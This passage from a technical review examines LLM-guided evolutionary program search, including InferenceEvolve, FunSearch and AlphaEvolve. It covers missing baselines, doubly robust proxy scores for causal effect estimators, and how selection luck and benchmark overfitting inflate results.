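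Few of those iterations contributed directly to the result. The chain of ancestors from the final program back to the seed had a median length of six on the mathematical problems and four on the contests. Most other programs were on branches that did not lead to the final program, though some may have helped as examples in prompts.

The team used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was hyperparameter tuning, or changing constants such as a step size or a number of rounds. The types most likely to raise the score were rarer. Adding a new software library had 3.6 times the odds of an improvement, and changing the program's overall structure had 1.55 times. The library figure is uncertain because it is based on 104 edits, and libraries were the only type for which the model's labels agreed poorly with a human reviewer's. InferenceEvolve allows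 only four libraries, so it mostly rules out edits that add one.

The runs also re-added code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines exactly matched lines that the same chain of programs had deleted earlier, usually about five iterations before. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of these matches may be harmless, since many programs share trivial lines such as `else:`, and restoring a line is the right response to a failed experiment. But a better record of what the search had already tried could probably save some of this repeated work.

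Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found a similar tendency without selection. They had a language model change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and used a tiny language with commands such as "turn left". In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited, with only details such as a direction swapped. Traditional random mutation did not converge to a comparable degree. The tiny language exaggerates the effect because it allows fewer structures than Python. Still, a model that keeps rewriting its own output tends to return to the same few forms, which suggests why loops need islands, restarts or an archive that preserves variety.

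Breakthroughs also depend partly on luck. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program and gave each one to a model ten more times. Nearly all the replies were working programs, but almost none reproduced the original, and the median score was 76% of the original's. A good prompt therefore makes a strong program likely, but finding a new best program often takes several tries.

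One of their tests separated a program's structure from its constants. They took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems, had a model list the adjustable constants (typically six), and used a standard optimizer to try 24 settings. The tuned program beat its own original score in 22 of 36 cases. It also matched or beat the final result of the whole evolutionary run in 13 of the 15 cases where they made that comparison. In one run on Heilbronn triangles, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

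Much of the later work in those runs was therefore tuning that an ordinary optimizer does more efficiently. The earlier iterations still mattered because they produced the programs that the optimizer tuned. The test covers only mathematics, where a better score means a better answer. In the programming contests, some gains in public scores did not carry over to private tests.

### Where loops beat sampling

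Several other results suggest that building on earlier attempts does help. FunSearch never completed its set without evolution. In nine of ten comparisons, Google's ERA did better with its tree search than with many more independent attempts. In the Kaggle competitions, AIDE and sequential sampling both did better than independent sampling in most cases.

The model is probably part of the explanation. FunSearch used a small model to write short functions that had to compute the answer directly, and a single attempt rarely produced a good result. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a complete optimization program in one reply and let it run for five minutes, so a numerical optimizer did much of the searching that evolution did in FunSearch. The kind of task matters too. Software for prediction has many parts, such as cleaning the data, choosing a model and combining forecasts. Keeping partial improvements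 helps there because improving one part usually raises the score even if the others stay the same.

The comparisons that favor sampling also had small budgets. FunSearch's best run on strings of length 15 completed the set only after 1.7 million calls to the model, so a study that stopped after 2,000 programs would have missed this. The sphere results in the table also suggest that small budgets can miss gains, because no method came close to AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres on a $20 budget. But AlphaEvolve also used a scorer that gave partial credit for nearly fitting 593 spheres, so the evolutionary loop and the budget don't explain all of its result.

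Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets. They point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on finding proofs and noted that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve. Those experiments were still far smaller than the FunSearch runs. But InferenceEvolve made only 100 model calls per run, so the small-budget studies are more relevant to it.

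### InferenceEvolve's missing baselines

Wang and colleagues compared their evolved programs with programs that language models wrote without any search. They gave seven models the same description of the data, and each model had up to five attempts to produce one program that ran. They tested the programs on 50 replicates:

| Model | IHDP, √PEHE | ACIC 2022, RMSE | ACIC 2022, coverage of 90% intervals |
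|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 39.2 | 36% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.86 | 89.2 | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 2.02 | 19.4 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.40 | 89.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.11 | 68.9 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 5.68 | 33.1 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no valid program | no valid program | no valid program |

On IHDP, four of the six working programs had lower error than BART, the best ready-made method, which scored 2.41, though Claude Sonnet 4's program was lower by only 0.01. The comparison is loose because BART's figure comes from the 20 held-out replicates, and some IHDP replicates are much harder than others. The standard error of the 1.86 is 0.38, so the apparent lead over BART could be due to chance. The evolved programs had an average error of 1.39, lower than that of any of the six.

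On ACIC 2022, DeepSeek's single program had an RMSE of 19.4, close to the median of 18.8 for the evolved programs on their held-out replicates. But its intervals contained the true effect only 2% of the time, compared with a median of 84% for the evolved programs. The search started from GPT-5's program, which had an RMSE of 33.1. If it had started from DeepSeek's, the printed run's improvement to 15.2 would have looked much smaller. However, nobody could have known that DeepSeek's estimates were the most accurate without knowing the true effects.

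These tests measure a single attempt, while an evolutionary run keeps the best of 100. Any difference between the two could come from the extra attempts, the evolutionary loop or, on the three benchmarks that began with an X-learner, the better starting program. Wang and colleagues report no baseline that uses the same scorer to pick the best of 100 independent attempts.

The printed histories suggest that evolution's share of the gain differs between benchmarks. On IHDP, the X-learner seed already had a √PEHE of 1.61, and the final program reached 1.25. If these figures are comparable with BART's 2.41, the seed accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over BART. On ACIC 2016, the seed was barely ahead of the best ready-made method, at 1.23 against 1.28. But one early edit produced the entire printed gain, to 1.03, by adding a propensity model and putting the two effect models in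 the right order. A batch of independent rewrites of the seed might well have contained that edit.

The best evidence that the evolutionary loop helps comes from ACIC 2022. In the printed run, new best programs appeared until iteration 88, and most retained what earlier ones had added. Each addition improved accuracy or coverage, so the loop could build on partial improvements. However, the last refinements hardly reduced the RMSE.

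Search speed is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The median IHDP run had 90% of its final score by iteration 5, which leaves little time for evolution, while the median LaLonde run needed about 75 iterations to get there. But the seed program's high score can explain the IHDP result, and slow progress on LaLonde doesn't prove that evolution was necessary, since the best of a growing number of independent attempts also improves slowly.

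The ready-made methods were also at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues did not tune them for each benchmark, while the evolved programs got 100 rounds of feedback from the scorer. They also did not compare the evolved programs with AutoML, which is software that automatically chooses and tunes prediction models. They say that future work should do both. Several distinctive features of the evolved programs are constants that an optimizer could search for without a language model, such as the 70/30 mix of outcome models on IHDP and the 5% increase in the standard error on ACIC 2022.

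A fair test would cost little. One could ask the same models for 100 independent rewrites of the seed, score them on the same search replicates, and run the best one once on the held-out replicates. Sequential sampling and an optimizer that tunes the seed's constants could be tested the same way. Wang and colleagues' illustrative token counts put an evolutionary run at a few dollars, and independent rewrites would need shorter prompts. Their twelve main runs per benchmark already show how much results vary between runs, so repeating each baseline twelve times would make the comparison reasonably precise.

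## Scoring an estimator when the true effect is unknown

Every InferenceEvolve result so far comes from a search that scored its programs with true effects, which are known only because someone simulated the outcomes. Real data contain only the characteristics, the treatments and the observed outcomes, so the search needs a proxy for the true error that the scorer can compute from those data. The rest of the loop stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran 48 searches this way, 12 on each benchmark, and then used the true effects to measure how good the resulting programs were.

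### The doubly robust pseudo-outcome

Since nobody can observe an individual effect, the scorer needs a substitute target for each person. The doubly robust calculation provides one, the pseudo-outcome:

$$\tilde\tau = \begin{cases} (\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0) + \dfrac{Y - \hat\mu_1}{\hat e} & \text{for a treated person,} \\[2ex] (\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0) - \dfrac{Y - \hat\mu_0}{1 - \hat e} & \text{for an untreated person.} \end{cases}$$

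$Y$ is the person's outcome, $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\hat e$ is the estimated propensity score. The DR-learner fits a model to these numbers, and a proxy score uses them to check another estimator's estimates.

Take a treated person with an outcome of 10, predicted outcomes of 8 and 5, and a propensity score of 0.25. The models predict an effect of 3, but the outcome was 2 higher than predicted. One in four similar people gets the treatment, so the error counts four times:

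$$\tilde\tau = 8 - 5 + \frac{10 - 8}{0.25} = 3 + 8 = 11.$$

With a propensity score of 0.05, the error of 2 is multiplied by 20 and the pseudo-outcome is 3 + 40 = 43. An effect of 43 on this person is not credible, but the pseudo-outcome is right on average. Suppose the predictions are correct, and half of the treated people like this one have an outcome of 10 and half have 6. Their pseudo-outcomes are 11 and −5 at a propensity of 0.25, and 43 and −37 at 0.05. Both pairs average to the true effect of 3.

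### Why a noisy target can still rank programs

Saito and Yasui (2019), in *Counterfactual Cross-Validation*, explain how such a target can identify the better of two programs. If the pseudo-outcomes are right on average for people with the same characteristics, then

$$E\bigl[(\tilde\tau - \hat\tau)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(\tau - \hat\tau)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(\tilde\tau - \tau)^2\bigr].$$

The left side is the program's expected error against the noisy target. On the right, the first term is the program's true squared error, and the second is the noise in the target. The noise term raises every program's expected error by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

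In the example with pseudo-outcomes of 11 and −5, suppose program A returns the true effect of 3 and program B returns 5. A's squared errors against the pseudo-outcomes are both 64. B's are 36 and 100, which average 68. The difference of 4 equals B's squared error against the true effect, (5 − 3)².

This holds on average, but a scorer has only a limited sample. In a sample of 100 people, B gets the better score if 57 or more have the pseudo-outcome 11, which happens about 10% of the time. With 1,000 people it almost never happens. With the noisier targets of 43 and −37, B gets the better score in 38% of samples of 100 people. Saito and Yasui prove more generally that the risk of a wrong ranking falls with the number of people and rises with the noise in the target. They therefore fit the outcome models in a way that keeps the noise small, and in their experiments the resulting score was better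 at choosing models than earlier proxy scores.

### When the ranking goes wrong

More data can't correct a target that is wrong on average. If the outcome models and the propensity model are both wrong, the pseudo-outcomes in the example might average 5 instead of 3. Program B then gets the better score, and does so more consistently as the sample grows.

An unmeasured confounder, such as motivation in the training example, also distorts the scores, even if the models fit the recorded data perfectly. The pseudo-outcomes then include earnings the course didn't cause, and programs with the same bias get the best scores. The scorer and the programs use the same columns, so nothing in the data can reveal the error.

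An experiment can reveal the true effect. Cinelli and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Shadish and others, who randomly assigned participants to either a randomized trial or a nonrandomized study. They could then compare adjusted estimates from the nonrandomized study with the trial's results.

The equation also assumes that a program's estimate for a person doesn't depend on the noise in that person's own outcome. Researchers comparing estimators usually ensure this by training them on one sample and scoring them on another, as *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) does. But InferenceEvolve's programs receive the outcomes of the people whose effects they estimate.

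Suppose a program subtracts the predicted untreated outcome, 5, from each treated person's real outcome, 10 or 6, and returns effects of 5 and 1. Each estimate is off by 2, so the program is worse than A, which is exactly right. But its squared errors against the targets 11 and −5 are both 36, while A's are both 64, so it scores better than A. Cross-fitting the scorer's nuisance models doesn't prevent this, because each person's outcome still enters the pseudo-outcome directly. Any method flexible enough to follow the noise in the outcomes gets part of the same advantage, even if it wasn't designed to exploit the scorer.

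### What tests of proxy scores have found

*In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) compares pseudo-outcome scores with two alternatives. One is to measure how well an estimator predicts the recorded outcomes, as NESTER does. This needs no propensity model, but it can rank the wrong estimator higher. For example, an estimator whose predictions are 1 too high with treatment and 1 too low without it gets the effect wrong by 2. Another whose predictions are 2 too high in both cases predicts outcomes worse but gets the effect exactly right. Outcome prediction also can't be used to score DR- or R-learners, which return only effects, not predicted outcomes.

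The other option is a plug-in score, which fits a second effect estimator to held-out data and treats its estimates as the truth. Choosing the second estimator raises the original question again. Curth and van der Schaar also suspected that such a score would favor estimators built like the one used for scoring, which they call congeniality bias.

To test this, they took the real characteristics from ACIC 2016 and simulated their own treatments and outcomes, so that they could vary the confounding and the complexity of the effect. The ten candidates were five meta-learners, each built once with boosted trees and once with linear regression. They used each score to pick one candidate, then used the true effects to measure how good the pick was. No score was best in every setting, but pseudo-outcome scores did best overall, and the version based on the R-loss, the quantity that an R-learner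 minimizes, often came closest to a perfect choice.

Curth and van der Schaar then counted which estimators each score selected when it missed the best one. Plug-in scores often selected estimators of the same type as the one used to build the score, most clearly when that was an S-learner. Scores built with linear regression mostly favored linear candidates, and scores built with boosted trees favored boosted trees. This bias was weaker for pseudo-outcome scores.

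*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, with 34 proxy scores, 415 candidate estimators and 78 datasets. ACIC 2016 supplied 75 of the datasets, and the other three came from generative models of real data, two on LaLonde's job training and one on twins. The table shows the percentage by which the squared error of each score's chosen estimator exceeded that of the best candidate, so 0% would be perfect. The two LaLonde columns use comparison groups from different surveys, and the first is the survey named in InferenceEvolve's prompt.

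| Proxy score | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde, income survey | LaLonde, population survey | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust pseudo-outcome | 56% | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Plug-in T-learner | 56% | 42% | 16% | 31% |
| Plug-in S-learner | 95% | 74% | 90% | 29% |
| Propensity-weighted pseudo-outcome | 321% | 32% | 25% | 37% |
| R-loss | 400% | 67% | 83% | 60% |

Doubly robust scores were among the best on every group of datasets. The plug-in T-learner tied with them, although plug-in scores had done badly in the earlier study. Mahajan and colleagues think this is because they tuned the scorer's nuisance models with AutoML, while earlier studies had tried only a few settings. When the doubly robust score used a single outcome model for treated and untreated people, instead of a separate model for each group, its excess error on ACIC 2016 rose from 56% to 93%.

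The two studies reached sharply different conclusions about the R-loss, although both used the real characteristics from ACIC 2016. They simulated outcomes and treatments differently and used different numbers of candidates, so the ranking of proxy scores seems to depend on the simulation, as the ranking of estimators does.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried choosing in two steps. They first picked the best candidate within each family of estimators, using a score suited to that family, and then compared the winners. This did better than choosing in one step in about 29% of cases, and in the rest the difference was within the noise. It improved some scores greatly, including one that estimates the policy value, which is the average outcome if everyone got the treatment an estimator recommends. On ACIC 2016, the doubly robust version of this score picked estimators with about 14 times the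 squared error of the best candidate, though the result varied widely between repetitions. With two steps, the error was 64% above the best candidate's. This fits the advice in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) to remove clearly weak models before choosing by policy value.

In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) studied scores that need no nuisance models. One is the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people among the 20% for whom an estimator predicts the largest effects. On semi-synthetic benchmarks, the estimator with the best √PEHE ranked 13th out of 19 on average by this score. Panagopoulos concludes that √PEHE shouldn't be the only standard.

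However, the raw difference doesn't adjust for confounding, and treatment isn't random in IHDP or ACIC 2016, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the ranking measure. In a randomized experiment the measure would be fair, but it still wouldn't assess the size of the effects, since multiplying every estimated effect by ten wouldn't change the score.

### How InferenceEvolve scores programs without the truth

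On IHDP, ACIC 2016 and LaLonde, Wang and colleagues' proxy combines three errors:

- $P$, the root mean squared difference between the program's individual effects and the pseudo-outcomes.
- $A$, the difference between the program's ATE and the average of the pseudo-outcomes, which is the AIPW estimate.
- $R$, the R-loss of the program's individual effects, divided by the variance of the outcome.

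The scorer computes nuisance predictions with two-fold cross-fitting. It calculates one set of pseudo-outcomes using ridge regression and another using boosted trees, then averages the two. It estimates propensity scores with logistic regression and clips them to between 0.05 and 0.95, so no one's prediction error is multiplied by more than 20. Wang and colleagues fixed these models in advance, whereas Mahajan and colleagues tuned theirs for each dataset.

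The R-loss is less sensitive to extreme propensity scores. With correct nuisance models, its expected value before the division is a constant plus the average of

$$e(x)\,\bigl(1 - e(x)\bigr)\,\bigl(\tau(x) - \hat\tau(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The factor $e(1 - e)$ is 0.25 at a propensity of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.05, so an error at 0.05 counts about a fifth as much. The pseudo-outcome fit weights everyone equally, but its targets are very noisy for people with extreme propensities.

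The three errors then enter one formula:

$$L = 0.5\,\varphi(P) + 0.3\,\lambda\,\varphi(A) + 0.2\,\varphi(R), \qquad \varphi(x) = \frac{\log(1 + x)}{1 + \log(1 + x)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + L}.$$

The function $\varphi$ maps any error to a number between 0 and 1, and a higher $S$ is better. As in the true score, $\lambda$ is 0.2, 1 or 5. When $\lambda$ is 5, the ATE term has a weight of 1.5, three times that of the pseudo-outcome fit. Wang and colleagues report that the scores are fairly stable when the weights change.

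Noise in the pseudo-outcomes makes differences in $P$ count for less against the other terms of $L$, though it doesn't change how $P$ alone ranks programs. Suppose the typical noise is 8, as in the example with targets of 11 and −5. A program with a true √PEHE of 2 then has $P = \sqrt{64 + 4} \approx 8.25$, and one with a √PEHE of 1 has $P = \sqrt{64 + 1} \approx 8.06$. Halving the true error lowers the first term of $L$ by only 0.001, while reducing $A$ from 0.11 to 0.10 lowers the second term by 0.002 at $\lambda = 1$. With noisy targets, the search therefore gains little from improving its estimates of individual effects, except through the R-loss.

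ACIC 2022 needs a different proxy because its programs return no individual effects. For each replicate, the scorer computes a doubly robust difference-in-differences estimate. It models the untreated practices' spending before and after the treatment began, models which practices got the treatment, and combines the two. This estimate replaces the true effect in the score:

$$L = 0.6\,\varphi(\text{error}) + 0.25\,\lambda\,C + 0.15\,\varphi(\text{width}).$$

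The error is the average distance between the program's estimate and the scorer's. The term $C$ depends mostly on how far the hit rate is from 90%, where the hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the scorer's estimate. The last term penalizes the average width of the intervals, a penalty that the true score doesn't include.

With more than 20 replicates, as in the main runs, 30% of $C$ also depends on interval width. The scorer calculates the expected width of a 90% interval from the standard deviation of the estimates across replicates. If the standard deviation is $20, the expected width is 2 × 1.645 × 20 ≈ $66, and an average width of $132 is 100% too wide. The expected width is probably too large, because the true effect also differs between replicates, which adds to the spread.

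### Results with proxy scores

The table compares the 12 proxy-guided runs on each benchmark with the 12 main runs that used true scores. All errors are true errors on held-out replicates.

| Benchmark and measure | Best ready-made method | Mean run, true score | Mean run, proxy score | Best run, proxy score | Share of proxy runs beating the ready-made method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, √PEHE | 2.41 | 1.39 ± 0.02 | 1.63 ± 0.31 | 1.03 | 83% |
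| IHDP, ATE error | 0.110 | 0.081 ± 0.005 | 0.084 ± 0.003 | 0.074 | 100% |
| ACIC 2016, √PEHE | 1.28 | 1.01 ± 0.04 | 2.04 ± 0.20 | 1.50 | 0% |
| ACIC 2016, ATE error | 0.147 | 0.114 ± 0.011 | 0.170 ± 0.008 | 0.156 | 0% |
| LaLonde, √PEHE | 0.765 | 0.704 ± 0.016 | 0.754 ± 0.017 | 0.693 | 67% |
| LaLonde, ATE error | 0.048 | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.070 ± 0.005 | 0.054 | 0% |
| ACIC 2022, RMSE | 23.40 | 22.58 ± 2.39 | 19.72 ± 1.33 | 16.85 | 83% |

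The mean across runs matters even more with proxy scores than with true scores, because someone with real data couldn't tell which run was best. On IHDP, the best proxy-guided program had a lower √PEHE than the best program from any main run with true scores (1.03 against 1.22), but the mean across runs was higher. The standard error was about 15 times as large, so at least one run must have done badly. The mean was still 32% below BART's error, which makes IHDP the clearest success for individual effects.

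On ACIC 2022, the proxy runs' average RMSE was 2.9 lower than that of the runs with true scores. That gap is only about one standard error of the difference, so it could be chance, and it would be surprising if an estimated target really guided the search better than the truth. The advantage over the ready-made method is nearly three standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance.

The search may have succeeded partly because the scorer already contains a good estimator. A program that reproduced the scorer's difference-in-differences calculation would have no error in the most heavily weighted term, and difference-in-differences methods suit this benchmark. The search may therefore have mostly rediscovered the scorer's own estimate. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate that estimate is by itself, so we can't tell whether the search improved on it.

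On LaLonde, the average proxy run was barely better than BART on √PEHE, and no run estimated the average effect as well as the raw difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people.

Searching with the proxy clearly failed on ACIC 2016. Even the best run had a √PEHE 17% higher than the causal forest's, and the mean was 59% higher. Selecting by the proxy may even have made the programs worse than the seed. The seed had a √PEHE of 1.225 in the printed history of a true-score run, lower than any proxy run's, though the figures may not be comparable.

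Wang and colleagues don't explain the failure, and they call designing a good proxy an open problem. Estimates of the average effect suffered much less than estimates of individual effects, which fits two of the weaknesses above. Noisy targets leave little reward for better individual estimates, and programs that fit noise in the outcomes can score well while getting individual effects wrong. Mahajan and colleagues' results for the R-loss on ACIC 2016 are another reason for caution, though the R-loss has only a fifth of the total weight. Poor overlap in the ACIC 2016 data may also have contributed, since the scorer's own models then have to extrapolate too.

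Wang and colleagues conclude that proxy-guided programs beat the best baselines on three of the four benchmarks, although on one of those three, LaLonde, this is true only for individual effects.

### Do the proxies track the truth?

To validate the proxies, Wang and colleagues correlated them with true results:

| Benchmark | Quantities compared | Correlation | Data points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
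| IHDP | proxy score and true score of final programs | 0.97 | 4 | 0.03 |
| LaLonde | proxy score and true score of final programs | 0.77 | 4 | 0.23 |
| ACIC 2016 | proxy score and true score of final programs | 0.50 | 3 | 0.67 |
| ACIC 2022 | hit rate and true coverage | 0.99 | 76 | below 0.001 |

The first three correlations provide almost no evidence because they rest on so few runs. If two sets of four normally distributed scores are independent, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a correlation of 0.77 or stronger in either direction occurs 23% of the time. With three points, a correlation of 0.50 or stronger in either direction occurs two-thirds of the time.

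Final programs are also the wrong sample for testing the proxy, because the proxy is used to choose among the candidates within a run, and most of those are not final programs. Since the benchmarks include true effects, it would be easy to score many more programs both by the proxy and against the true effects. The project archives the programs from every fifth iteration, so 12 runs would give about 240 programs per benchmark.

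The 0.99 for ACIC 2022 is based on many more data points, but they are not independent. A run has 20 checkpoints, so the 76 points could come from as few as four runs. The figure also covers only the intervals, not the accuracy of the estimates, which has the largest weight in the score.

The correlation is also a rank correlation, which measures only whether two lists have the same order. The level matters too, because the score rewards hit rates close to 90%. Suppose three programs have hit rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, and their intervals contain the true effect 40%, 55% and 70% of the time. The rank correlation is 1, but the intervals of the program with the 90% hit rate miss the true effect 30% of the time instead of 10%. This could happen if a program's estimates resemble the scorer's, because both can then be wrong in the same direction.

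### Comparing estimators more safely

Recent work on choosing estimators puts more emphasis on uncertainty. *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator* (2024) estimates the relative error, which is the difference between two estimators' errors, instead of each error separately. For one person, the difference between the squared errors of B and A is

$$(\hat\tau_B - \tau)^2 - (\hat\tau_A - \tau)^2 = (\hat\tau_B - \hat\tau_A)(\hat\tau_B + \hat\tau_A - 2\tau).$$

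The term $\tau^2$ cancels, so the unknown effect appears only once and without a square, and an unbiased estimate of $\tau$ gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. The paper proves that the estimated relative error is unbiased if either the propensity model or the outcome models are correct, which isn't true of the estimated error of a single estimator. In one of its examples, the 90% intervals for the separate errors were too wide to show which of two estimators was better, but the interval for the relative error was narrow enough to do so. A search could use such an interval to check whether its final program beats the seed.

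When there are many candidate estimators, it may be more honest not to name a single winner. *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) tests each candidate against the others and returns a set that contains the best one with a chosen probability. Which estimator is best also depends on the amount of data. *Model selection with uncertainty in estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) points out that most theory concerns which model is best with unlimited data, but an analyst needs to know which is better at the sample size at hand.

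Other work reduces the noise in the target. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) denoises pseudo-outcomes and uses the result to decide for which people an estimator's predictions are trustworthy. *Structure-Adaptive Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Kernel Methods* (2026) splits the data into three parts, one to train the candidates, one to build the target, and one to choose the winner. It also truncates values to limit the variance.

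InferenceEvolve could adopt that separation by giving each program two tables, one with outcomes to learn from and one without outcomes, for which the program must estimate effects. The scorer would compute pseudo-outcomes only for the people in the second table, so a program could no longer improve its score by fitting the noise in their outcomes. Each program would have fewer people to learn from, which would matter most on IHDP because it has only 139 treated infants.

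## Overfitting to the benchmark

A search that scores programs against true effects can still overfit, so that its programs improve on the scoring datasets but not on new ones. Any search that tries many programs on limited data can favor some that score well by luck. Programs can also adapt to peculiarities that all the scoring datasets share.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

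Suppose that 100 programs are equally good, and that each one's score is its real quality plus random noise. The top scorer is then simply the luckiest. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the top score exceeds the program's real quality by this much on average:

| Equally good programs | Excess of the top score, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
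| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of programs. It shrinks with more data, since four times as many scoring datasets halve the noise.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the best of 100 scores is about 3.5 above the average. Half of that lead is real, and the other half disappears on new data. Noise can also lead the search to miss the best program in the batch, which is on average 2.5 above the mean in real quality, compared with 1.8 for the program it selects.

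A fresh test set corrects the winner's score because its noise did not affect which program the search picked. The fresh set can't recover the better programs that the search passed over.

A test set gives a fair measure only as long as nobody acts on its results. For example, a researcher could score 101 lists of random answers on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse all the answers in any list that got less than half right, and take the majority vote on each question. The vote would get about 60% right on this test and 50% on any other, even though the researcher never saw the answer to any question. Researchers who revise a prompt after each look at the held-out score leak information in the same way, but more slowly.

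Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Science* in 2015. The analyst can access the held-out data only through an algorithm. If the training and held-out results roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

### Searches that picked lucky programs

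In one test, Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to find scaffolds, which are chains of model calls that together solve a problem. Each method scored its scaffolds on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with three attempts at each question. They then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 questions. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% for every search method, including independent sampling, but by only about 5% for majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts. Nobody had picked majority voting for its 2024 score, so its drop probably shows how much harder the 2025 questions were.

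Luck in selection could explain the rest. For majority voting, the team estimated that reducing the standard deviation of accuracy to half a percentage point would take about 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, it would be about 2.2 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it is. When the team scored the winners again with ten attempts per question, their 2024 accuracies fell too. One run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold then beat one run of the scaffold from independent sampling 49% of the time, so the two performed about equally well.

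As a remedy, Gideoni and colleagues scored every scaffold with a few attempts, then re-scored the top 20% with more. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly. They also chose the scaffold most likely to win when each one runs once, rather than the one with the highest average, because an average can hide what usually happens. For example, a scaffold that gets 12% right nine times out of ten and 100% once averages 20.8%, which beats one that always gets 20%, but it loses nine comparisons in ten. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that still performed well on the 2025 questions, where it did about as well as majority voting with ten answers.

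Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found a similar gap on 22 Kaggle competitions. Each agent had 24 hours per competition to write and improve prediction programs. It scored them by cross-validation, which means training on part of the available data and testing on the rest, and submitted the one with the best score. The researchers measured success as the share of attempts that would have earned a medal on the hidden test data. For AIDE, the program search that Gideoni and colleagues also used, the medal rate implied by its cross-validation scores rose throughout the 24 hours, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

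To locate the loss, the team let the agents use the hidden test scores. Using them only to choose the final program raised medal rates by 9 to 11.6 percentage points. The best agent without this help had a medal rate of about 47%. For the agents that used tree search and evolution, guiding the whole search by test scores gave no further gain, because these agents had already found good programs but submitted the wrong ones. For the two agents that always built on their current best program, the final choice explained more than 60% of the gap.

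The true loss is probably somewhat smaller than these figures. Picking the program with the highest test score partly rewards luck on the test, so it gives the agents a higher score than a perfect judge of quality would. The gain of about 10 points from submitting the three highest-scoring programs and counting the best result is probably overstated for the same reason.

In programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether gains on public tests carried over to the contests' private ones. They had 30 pairs of a search system and a problem. In nine pairs the final program beat the seed program on both sets of tests. In another nine the public score rose and the private score fell, and in the remaining 12 the private score didn't change. Their text says that two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but their own counts make it three:

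| System | Problems scored | Better on both tests | Better in public, worse in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Two of these nine losses were trivial, at three rating points or less, while three were larger than 200 points. The table also has too few problems per system, six to nine, to rank the systems. On one problem OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points in private while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, so a good public score was a poor guide to how a program would do in private.

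### Packing rules on other kinds of items

In all these cases, the test data were roughly similar to the scoring data. A program can pass such a test and still depend on features that both sets share. FunSearch's packing rules are the best-studied example, because anyone can run them on new items.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved rules and five handmade ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved rules came from FunSearch and two from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. Best fit, the simple rule that FunSearch started from, came first overall. FunSearch's main rule for the OR datasets came second. It was close behind on most datasets but was never the sole winner on any.

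FunSearch's rule for Weibull items came last on every dataset, using on average 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.85% more for best fit. Sim and colleagues did confirm the original, very narrow result. On items from the distribution the rule evolved on, with 5,000 items per problem, it used 0.69% more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.14% more for best fit.

Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the constants in the evolved rules with a standard tuning program. They tuned each rule on only five problems from the distribution it had evolved on, then tested it on other problems from that distribution. The Weibull rule hardly changed, but the main OR rule lost most of its advantage:

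| Test set | Best fit | OR rule as evolved | OR rule after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.71% |
| OR2 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 6.06% |
| OR3 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 5.54% |
| OR4 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 5.16% |

The most likely explanation is that the tuning overfitted to the five problems. FunSearch had used 40 problems to evolve and choose the rule. InferenceEvolve also used five replicates to guide its search on IHDP, though each contains 747 infants.

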